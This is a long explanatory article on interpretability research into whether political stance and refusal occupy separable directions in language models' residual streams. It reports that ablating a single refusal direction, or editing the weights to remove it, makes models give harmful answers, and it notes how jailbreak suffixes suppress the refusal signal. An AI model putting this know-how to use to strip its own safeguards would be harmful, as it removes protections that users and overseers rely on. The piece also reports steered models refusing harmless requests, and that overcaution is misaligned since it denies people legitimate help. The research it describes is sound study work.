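# Are political stance and refusal separable directions inside language models?

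## What does it mean for two behaviours to be separate directions?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then use alignment training, such as learning from human feedback, to shape how it behaves with users. The resulting models refuse some requests, mostly those where an answer would help somebody cause harm. Their answers on political topics such as taxation, immigration or gun control also tend towards one side, whether or not the developer wanted that.

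Researchers can change a model's political stance or its refusals without retraining, by editing the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. For refusal, the edit can consist of deleting a single direction from those numbers. Someone who removes refusal to study a model's weaknesses does not expect its political stance to change, and someone who corrects a political lean does not want to weaken refusal. Whether an edit to one behaviour leaves the other unchanged depends on how separable the two are inside the model. "Separable" can mean at least three things, and the two behaviours can be separable in one sense but not in another.

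### The residual stream and the linear representation hypothesis

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as two additions. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the vector has 4,096 entries. The vector's value at one layer and one token is called an activation, written h below.

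The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent human-recognisable concepts as directions in this space. A direction is a vector of length one, and the further h extends along it, the more of the concept is present. In the classic example, repeated in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". To explain why this might happen, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, built a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction in which the training objective and the built-in tendencies of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) together produce linear representations of concepts. Some of the theory's predictions also held in LLaMA-2.

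The linear representation hypothesis remains a working assumption, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is a family of claims. A concept might be a displacement, like the step from "women" to "men", something a linear formula can read off the activation, or one term in a sum that makes up the activation. These are different mathematical objects, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. A concept also doesn't have to fit on a single line. Models represent days of the week and months on circles, which need two dimensions. So political stance could have an orderly representation inside a model without being a single direction.

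### Finding a direction

The simplest method is difference-in-means. A researcher collects two contrasting sets of text, records the activations, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h over set A) − (mean of h over set B), rescaled to length one.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". Subtracting one set from the other removes what they have in common and leaves whatever differs on average, including differences the researcher didn't intend.

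The choice of the two sets therefore determines what the direction tracks, and three choices are common in work on politics and refusal. The first is to subtract harmless requests from harmful ones, which gives candidates for the refusal direction. Strictly, this contrast is about harm, but Arditi and colleagues could call the result a refusal direction because they kept the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusal and whose addition best induced it.

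A political-sensitivity direction comes from contrasting prompts on sensitive topics with prompts on ordinary ones. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, built one from questions about Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang and other subjects that the Chinese government censors, with matched controls on other topics. A denunciation of the Tiananmen crackdown and a defence of it should both score high along such a direction.

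Finding a stance direction requires texts that take opposite sides of the same question, such as arguments for and against a higher minimum wage, and the direction should put the two sides at opposite ends. Researchers often call this a "political direction", but they also use that name for the direction that represents a model's sensitivity to political topics, as Frank does. Because of the shared name, readers may wrongly apply findings about one to the other. If a model's sensitivity direction lies far from its refusal direction, we can't infer anything from that about its lean to the left or right.

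A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label such as party or topic. It computes a score w·h + b from the activation vector h, and the weight vector w serves as a direction. High accuracy on the training prompts is weaker evidence than it appears, because with 48 examples and 4,096 numbers per example, some plane nearly always separates the two groups. Frank's probes perfectly separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 controls, but similar probes also perfectly separated food from technology, and even fitted labels shuffled at random. Testing on prompts left out of training is much more informative. In that test, probes trained on true labels were 73 to 100 per cent accurate across eight models, while those trained on shuffled labels were about 50 per cent accurate, which is chance. When Frank left out a whole topic at a time, accuracy at each model's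 best layer was 94 to 100 per cent.

Sparse autoencoders are networks trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect the features to work out what each one responds to. This approach can cover many features at once, but in *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) point to growing evidence that these dictionaries often miss a model's true features and perform worse than simpler baselines on practical tasks.

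Whether two behaviours appear to be separate directions can depend on the method used to find those directions. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) examined six properties in five models. The six directions were nearly at right angles when taken from probe weights, with an average overlap below 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they were taken from raw mean differences, a single shared component accounted for 68 to 97 per cent of the variance. Any test of whether stance and refusal are separate therefore has to be interpreted in light of how the two directions were found.

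### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets which way it goes. Directional ablation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures the component of an activation h along v. Ablation subtracts (h·v)v from h to give h'. Because v has length one, h'·v = h·v − h·v = 0. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while the amount ablation removes depends on each activation's component along v. Arditi and colleagues used both operations on 13 open chat models. Ablating the refusal direction at all layers and tokens sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

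Harmless text may typically have a nonzero component along v, so zero is not always a natural value to set it to. One variant in the *SteeringSafety* benchmark (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the component to its average on the contrasting prompts instead.

### Three senses of "separable"

In the *geometric* sense, the refusal direction r and a political direction p are separable if the cosine of the angle between them is small in magnitude relative to a sensible baseline. The cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so for vectors of length one it is r·p. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

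The directions p and r are separate in the *causal* sense if steering along p shifts political answers as much after ablating r as before, and r still controls refusal after ablating p. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related test called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined. The test measures how strongly a direction is present, which is close to measuring its effect on behaviour but not quite the same.

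The *behavioural* sense ignores the inside of the model. Edit one behaviour, rerun the tests for the other, and see whether the scores moved. An unintended change is entanglement, which Siu and colleagues measure as

entanglement = √( average of (score after edit − score before)² )

taken over all the datasets that the edit was not aimed at. One of theirs records how often a model agrees with left-leaning statements. Squaring means that a shift to the left and a shift to the right both count. Averaging means that a large political shift can disappear among many small ones, so for the present question the single political entry tells more than the total.

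People who use edited models care about the behavioural sense. Researchers often report the geometric sense, which takes by far the least computation to test because it requires a dot product and no generated text.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation reads 10 along the refusal direction and 3 along the political direction, so h·r = 10 and h·p = 3. Write c for the cosine of r and p. Ablating r leaves this reading along p:

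h'·p = h·p − (h·r)(r·p) = 3 − 10c

If c is 0.06, the political reading falls from 3 to 2.4. If c is 0.93, it becomes −6.3, and an edit aimed only at refusal has turned a mild reading into a strong one of the opposite sign. Both cosines come from real models. Frank found about 0.06 between the political-sensitivity and refusal directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, and 0.93 in the early layers of GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The second figure is fragile: with a broader set of political prompts it dropped to 0.16. (The pair of readings is also an odd one at c = 0.93, where an activation that reads 10 on r would normally read about 9 on p. The numbers stay fixed only to show what the cosine does.)

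Ablating one direction can greatly change the reading along another even when the cosine between them is low. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees, between a direction for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself. Putting that cosine into the formula gives 3 − 2.52 = 0.48, so ablating r removes about five-sixths of the reading along p. The loss is large because the activation has much more of r than of p. If h·r were 0, ablating r would change nothing at that point, whatever the cosine. The same edit can therefore leave the reading for a bland question about tax policy almost unchanged but distort the reading for a political question that resembles a harmful request.

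### How small is a small cosine?

In a space with many dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this baseline and notes that a cosine beyond 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero.

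By that standard, a cosine of 0.06 is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Yet some interpretability work, according to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, counts anything below 0.1 as nearly orthogonal. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. When Frank repeatedly resampled the prompts behind the Qwen3-8B figure, the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.07 to 0.11, much wider than the spread for random vectors. A direction can also be accurate enough to detect a concept but far too noisy for measuring angles. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors built from eight stories on each side of a contrast sorted unseen stories well, but two vectors built independently for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose above 0.9.

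The larger problem is that real activations do not spread evenly over the available dimensions. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found that hidden representations in many transformers point in much more similar directions than random vectors would, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced such similarity to a few dominant dimensions. Difference-in-means cancels an offset that all activations share, but not the uneven spread.

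*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared one steering vector from Qwen3-14B with random directions. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014, which rose to 0.34 when the random directions came from the space spanned by the eight main axes of the model's activations.

Directions for real concepts look more like the second case. The 500 concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) have 5,376 dimensions, so chance would give a spread of about 0.014. The measured spread was 0.281, which is what random vectors would show in about 13 dimensions. Using a different method, Scherbakov and colleagues found that their 1,036 concept directions behaved as if they filled roughly ten dimensions, the largest of which ran from good to bad.

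The random-vector baseline is therefore only a first check. A cosine of 0.2 between stance and refusal would be very unlikely for random vectors but ordinary for two real concepts. It is fairer to compare it with the cosines between other concept directions found in the same way in the same model. Researchers can also correct for the uneven spread of activations. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a whitened cosine, which replaces r·p with r·Σ⁻¹p and rescales, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations at that layer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a "causal inner product" intended to put probing and steering into one geometry. Yao and colleagues would add that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't specify any of these measures. The researcher has to choose one, and the measured angle depends on that choice.

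A direction can also change from layer to layer, so it is safer to compare r and p at the same layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared directions with their own counterparts at other layers in four models. For most directions, the cosine was about 0.5 between layers two apart and close to chance between layers eight apart. There are exceptions, including one direction in the same study that kept its orientation across 14 to 16 layers.

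### Why a small angle does not settle the rest

In the worked example, which describes one layer, ablating r leaves the reading along p exactly unchanged if r and p are perpendicular. Later layers are not linear, so ablating r can still change the reading along p there. For example, a unit in a later layer might switch on only when the reading along r is high, and write its output along p. Ablating r would keep that unit off and so lower the reading along p in the layers that follow.

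Wollschläger and colleagues observed such an effect. They searched for a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, ran 128 harmful instructions through the model, and ablated each direction in turn. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They also found pairs that barely affected each other, but only by adding that requirement to the search.

The most direct test of whether angles predict side effects is *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026). Raj steered four models along directions for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and measured the effect on the other six each time. Steering at seven depths, with pushes of equal relative size, gave 1,176 measurements. The signed cosine between two directions had a weak rank correlation (0.29) with the signed side effect. The 0.04 correlation between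 the size of the cosine and the size of the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The cosine therefore weakly predicted which way another behaviour would move, but was almost no help in predicting how far. None of the seven behaviours was political stance, the scores came from two-way choices, and most side effects were small, which left little for any predictor to explain. Even so, the result gives little support for using an angle to infer that two behaviours are independent.

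Stance and refusal can also be causally separable without being behaviourally separable. When a model stops declining political questions, there are more political answers to score, so its average stance may shift even though nothing along the stance direction has changed.

Finally, a behaviour may have more than one direction, in which case the cosine with any single one is incomplete evidence. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes nearly perpendicular directions that all detect harmful intent well. A political direction could be perpendicular to one of them and overlap another. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) suggests that overlap with other such directions explains why steering vectors could still weaken safety after their overlap with the refusal direction was removed.

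Refusal shows the same pattern. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating a refusal direction derived from safety prompts brought refusals of many harmful requests close to zero, but models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in categories unrelated to safety. A model that declines a question only because it is political is also refusing for a reason other than safety. It is unclear whether ablating the usual refusal direction would stop these political refusals.

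## Is refusal a single direction?

In the worked example above, we assumed that a model has one refusal direction, r. Arditi and colleagues gave strong evidence that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off. But they did not show that it is the only one, and later researchers have found several.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from its activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They took these activations at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request but not yet begun to reply.

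The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. After ablation, they refused less and gave unsafe answers. On a second test set, HarmBench, ablation raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 7 to 79 per cent in Qwen 7B and from 8.5 to 78 per cent in Qwen 72B. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

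Editing the weights has the same effect as ablating activations. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, the edited matrix is

W' = W − r rᵀW

and its output has no component along r. People have since published models edited in this way, which they call abliterated models.

The results for Llama-2 were less clear. With its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the edited 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to only 4 per cent of HarmBench requests, compared with 63 per cent without the prompt. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, so the model may have had another way to refuse after the edit removed the direction. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because further tests suggested that the model families also differ in how they respond to system prompts generally.

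Arditi and colleagues also looked for side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, topics close to those that models decline to discuss. None of these tests measured political stance.

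Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. The experiment can't show that the direction is unique, because if refusal required several directions, removing any one of them would stop it.

### Other directions that work

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They optimised for a direction that makes refusal more likely when added and removes it when ablated, with a penalty for changing answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating these directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and TruthfulQA scores fell 40 per cent less on average. Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.8 unmodified, 63.3 after ablation of the difference-in-means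 direction and 67.9 after ablation of the optimised one. Part of the side effect that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore came from the particular direction they ablated, rather than from the loss of refusal itself. Any political shift that follows ablation could also depend on which direction is ablated.

The search also turned up whole regions of refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ such that every combination

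r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ negative,

controls refusal. Such a region is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though more of the directions sampled from a cone failed as its dimension rose. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones of higher dimension than smaller ones.

A search through thousands of dimensions could find vectors that disrupt refusal but play no part in how the model normally refuses. Two further experiments suggest that the new directions are not of this kind. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several representationally independent directions together suppressed more refusals with each one added, and ablating four or more suppressed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that text added to a prompt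 could suppress one of the new directions, so the model's input does affect it. However, they trained all their directions towards the same example answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

### Judging harm and declining

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could track either the harm or the refusal that usually follows it. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for these requests tended to group by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they tended to group by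 whether the model went on to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Steering along either one made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

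The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a push towards refusing would favour that word whatever the model's assessment of harm. In the comments on a LessWrong post of the same title, a reader asked what would happen without the two prescribed answers. The reply was that outputs would be mixed, and that the model might ignore the question and refuse. The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of a request, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change it.

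Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal resolve a conflict in earlier results. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix, a string of text that defeats refusal, strongly suppressed their refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, but they noted that earlier researchers had found a representation of harmfulness that such suffixes barely altered. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, which would explain both observations. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation by fine-tuning models to tie the two directions together, so that an attack can't easily suppress refusal alone. Harmfulness may not be a single direction either. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model, found that subcategories of harmfulness share a structured space but do not converge on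 one direction.

A political direction could therefore overlap with harmfulness but not with refusal, or the reverse. Comparing it with a single "refusal direction" could miss either case.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when they are asked to transcribe an audio file they cannot hear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, using 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones per category. The table compares ten of these directions in Gemma-2-9B with the eleventh, which comes from a general set of unsafe requests. It also gives the share of refusals that remained after the researchers ablated a single safety direction.

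| Category of request | Cosine with the general safety direction | Refusals remaining after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% |
| Other safety concerns | 0.66 | 15% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% |
| Over-refusal test set (XSTest) | 0.63 | 4% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.51 | 6% |
| Questions with no determinate answer | 0.31 | 45% |
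| Tasks the model cannot perform | 0.30 | 45% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34% |

Sampling error explains little of the spread, since directions computed from different samples of the same category had cosines above 0.95. If anything, the method understates the differences, because 10 of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the same pool of harmless prompts, which by itself tends to make them more alike.

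In this table, the angle is loosely related to behaviour. Refusals fell to 15 per cent or less in every category with a cosine above 0.5 and in no category below 0.5. However, incomplete requests, the category with the lowest cosine, did not have the most remaining refusals.

The directions had much more similar effects when used for steering. With a strong push, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of harmful prompts and at least 93 per cent of harmless ones, whichever of the 11 directions Joad and colleagues added. Rates this close to the maximum could hide differences between directions, so the results for weaker pushes are more informative. A moderate push along the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 66 per cent of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed twice the push to produce almost the same rates, 100 and 66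 per cent. The directions differed in how strong a push they needed, and much less in how many harmless prompts Gemma refused at a given rate of refusing harmful ones.

They also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. When a model steered along the direction for impossible tasks was asked how to steal money from an old lady, it answered that it was a text-based AI without a body. In Gemma, every refusal produced by that direction cited a limitation of this kind. In Llama-3-8B, the most common type of refusal was a claim not to understand the request, and it made up only 40 per cent of the total.

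Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain the shared trade-off. For each category, they ranked the features in Gemma by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. They describe a shared core, plus a tail of features tied to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with ten top features per category reproduced the trade-off, while random features had much weaker effects.

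The size of the core is uncertain. The paper reports that all 11 categories share nearly 900 features in each layer, which is impossible if some pairs share only 731. Few features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may also include many that hardly distinguish the two sets of prompts, which would inflate the overlap. The steering result with ten features is better evidence for a common mechanism.

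The effect of ablation depended heavily on which prompts were used to build the direction. Joad and colleagues built two directions for Gemma from the same public data set, each with 32 prompts per side. Ablating one stopped 2 per cent of the model's refusals, and ablating the other stopped 76 per cent. According to the paper's main results, ablating a direction built from an even mix of all 11 categories stopped 70 to 87 per cent of refusals across three models. In the appendix, however, such mixed directions average between 27 and 46 per cent, and the higher figures come from other selections of prompts. An ablation that leaves political answers unchanged is therefore informative only if it also removed most refusals.

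None of the 11 categories consists of requests that a model declines because they are political. Prompts about politics and law occur in all 11, which helps to show that the categories differ by more than topic. One of the shared features responds to requests for smears and disinformation, according to labels written by a language model. Four of the categories come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that divides unsafe requests into 44 topics. Xie and colleagues name political campaigning as a topic that many earlier benchmarks leave out and that developers may or may not wish to restrict. But Joad and colleagues merged the 44 topics into four broad groups, so any direction specific to political requests would have been averaged with the directions for other requests.

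### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Categories taken from different benchmarks differ in wording and subject as well as in the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls for wording and subject with 213 matched sets of four prompts. One prompt in each set asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. A second asks for something it should not give, such as the number of a real private individual. The other two are answerable versions of the first two, with nearly the same wording. Son and colleagues kept only sets for which all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the other two. The six models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in its released form and after extra training on both kinds of refusal.

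Son and colleagues computed one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals by subtracting each control from its partner. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, between a quarter and halfway through the network, their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79. They then split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a remainder. The shared part had length 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39, which they interpreted as a dominant common component. But these lengths follow from the cosine, so they add no information. For a cosine of 0.70, the shared part is √((1 + 0.70)/2) = 0.92. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a "shared" part of length 0.71.

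As separate evidence, a probe they trained to tell unsafe requests from controls also sorted the knowledge questions with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, about as well as it sorted unsafe requests. A probe trained on the knowledge questions was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on the unsafe requests, where chance is 50. The signal for safety refusals therefore seems more general, while the knowledge probe relies on something specific to unanswerable questions.

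Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies why. In the final layers, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The evidence for this order is weaker than the evidence for a shared component, because the remainder of 0.32 to 0.39 comes from the first half of the network, so the two kinds of refusal already differ there.

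The cosine also depends on the prompts. For Gemma-2-9B, Son and colleagues report 0.71 between knowledge and safety refusals. Joad and colleagues' closest comparison, between questions with no determinate answer and unsafe requests, gives 0.31 with one set of unsafe requests and 0.72 with another drawn from the same benchmark as the questions. Prompts with a common style or origin seem to yield more similar directions, and Son and colleagues deliberately matched their prompts. Their 20 topics include surveillance, fraud and extremism but not political opinion, so whether their result holds for political refusals still needs testing.

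### How many directions can work as one dial

The findings fit together if refusal has many inputs and a common output. Suppose that later layers produce a refusal whenever the activation's reading along some unit vector w is high enough. Two categories of refusal have directions that share a component c along w and otherwise point in perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂:

r₁ = c·w + s·u₁ and r₂ = c·w + s·u₂, where s = √(1 − c²).

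The cosine between r₁ and r₂ is then c². If c is 0.7, the cosine is 0.49, within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found typical. The two directions are clearly different, yet adding α times either one raises the component along w by the same amount, 0.7α. A direction with a smaller c needs a larger α to produce the same increase. The components along u₁ and u₂ can affect other things, such as the reason given for refusing.

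Unlike addition, ablation removes only the component that an activation already has along a direction. Suppose a prompt from the first category produces an activation with components of 10 along w and 10 along u₁. Its component along r₁ is 0.7 × 10 + 0.714 × 10 = 14.1, so ablating r₁ reduces the component along w to 10 − 0.7 × 14.1, or about 0.1, and the refusal disappears. A prompt from the second category has components of 10 along w and 10 along u₂, so its component along r₁ is only 7. The same ablation leaves 10 − 0.7 × 7 = 5.1 along w, which may still be enough for a refusal. This would explain why adding a safety direction can induce refusals of every kind, while ablating it can leave many refusals unrelated to safety in place.

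Real models are less tidy than this. The independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that there are several routes to refusal, which may only come together in later layers. But even the simple version shows what can go wrong when someone compares a political direction p with "the" refusal direction. The cosine with r₁ is

p·r₁ = c(p·w) + s(p·u₁)

and the two terms can cancel. If p·w is 0.3 and p·u₁ is about −0.29, the cosine with r₁ is zero, although steering along p would still turn the dial. Or p might overlap only with u₁, and then a sizeable cosine with r₁ would say nothing about whether the model refuses.

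A better geometric test compares p with a whole set of refusal directions. If b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the set, the length of p's projection onto it is

√((p·b₁)² + … + (p·bₙ)²)

If a political direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each of five orthogonal refusal directions, its projection onto the space they span is 0.45, so overlaps that might look minor individually can add up. Using five directions also raises the projection expected by chance, but only to about √(5/4,096) = 0.035 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The test covers only the kinds of refusal used to find the directions, so directions found from unsafe requests could miss an overlap with other kinds. The behavioural check has to cover those other kinds too, because after a political edit a model might still decline to help with crimes but be more likely to guess when it lacks the answer.

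## How do models represent political perspective?

Researchers need a stance direction before they can compare stance with refusal, and a stance direction is harder to define than a refusal direction. It is usually obvious whether a model has refused, but deciding how far left or right a text leans requires a label from outside the model. Researchers have used voting records, party membership and statements written for the purpose, and the direction they find depends partly on which label they use.

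### Ideology in the attention heads

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the DW-NOMINATE scores of 552 politicians from the 2019 to 2021 US Congress as labels. DW-NOMINATE is a statistical method from political science that places politicians on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their votes in Congress. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b for a statement by each politician, supplied the opening words of the answer, and recorded the activations at that point.

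Kim and colleagues recorded from attention heads, not directly from the residual stream. The heads in each layer work in parallel, and each computes a short vector x from the current and earlier tokens. A matrix Q then converts x to the length of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so Kim and colleagues trained 1,024 linear probes, one per head, to predict a politician's score from x.

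For politicians left out of training, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation with the true scores of 0.85 in Llama-2 and Mistral and 0.86 in Vicuna, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. With shuffled labels, the correlation was about 0.15. Small neural networks did about as well as the linear probes, which supports the view that these heads represent ideology linearly.

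Party alone could account for most of the 0.85 correlation, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the probes captured fine differences in ideology. Suppose the two parties are equally large and every Democrat scores to the left of every Republican, which is close to the truth for recent Congresses. A probe that identified party perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would then have an expected rank correlation of 0.75. Since the probes reached 0.85, they evidently picked up some of the order within parties as well.

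The prompts contained little except a name, so the probes could also have been detecting memorised facts about individual politicians. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that asked for a statement from one of 400 US news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant by politically balanced panels of analysts. This is good evidence that the probes found something more general than facts about individual politicians.

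They did less well outside the United States. The correlation in Llama-2 was 0.53 across 411 political parties worldwide. It was between 0.84 and 0.92 in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but weak or negative in some other countries. Any finding about how this direction relates to refusal therefore mainly concerns the American left and right.

### Steering the heads

To steer, Kim and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weight vector θ to the output of the most predictive heads at every token the model generated:

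x' = x + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations, and a positive α pushes towards the conservative side. They generated 1,134 statements on nine policy issues, varying α and the number of heads. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating of ten people, a mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

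When 64 or more attention heads were steered, the correlation between steering strength (α) and the slant of the text was 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and least well on issues such as free speech and trust in science. Without steering, all three models produced text on the liberal side of the midpoint. Values of α above 30 or below −30 mostly produced incoherent text.

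Steering can add a conservative position without removing the liberal one. With α at 20, a statement by Llama-2 on same-sex marriage first supported everyone's freedom to marry the person of their choice, and then defined marriage as between a man and a woman.

Some attention heads predict ideology without affecting it. In Llama-2, several heads in the last third of the network predicted politicians' ideology scores about as well as the best heads in the middle. Yet steering in layers 22 to 32 had no effect on slant (a correlation of −0.02), while steering in layers 1 to 21 had a clear effect (0.54). An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information, but the model may not use it any further. A researcher who measured the angle between stance and refusal at layer 26 of this model would therefore be using a stance direction that does not change the model's stance.

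Working with heads also complicates the comparison with refusal. Because Q converts each head's output, the push changes the residual stream by ασQθ, so the relevant cosine with the refusal direction r is

r·Qθ / ‖Qθ‖

where ‖Qθ‖ is the length of Qθ. Steering 96 heads adds up to 96 such vectors at many different layers, and no single angle describes them all. Kim and colleagues did not compare their directions with refusal.

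### Other languages, and more unusable answers

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used a similar method on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English, and the probe on the best head reached an accuracy of 0.90. They then steered the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total. They steered with the difference between the two classes' average activations instead of the probe weights, because earlier work had found mean differences more effective.

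They measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on an economic and a social axis. Steering moved the model in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt. The vectors came from English text but also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so at least part of what the heads represent does not depend on English vocabulary.

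The most accurate head was in layer 30 of 32, well inside the range of layers where steering had no effect in Llama-2. But Gurgurov and colleagues steered 256 heads at once, and several earlier layers also had accurate heads, so their result does not show that the late heads caused the steering effect.

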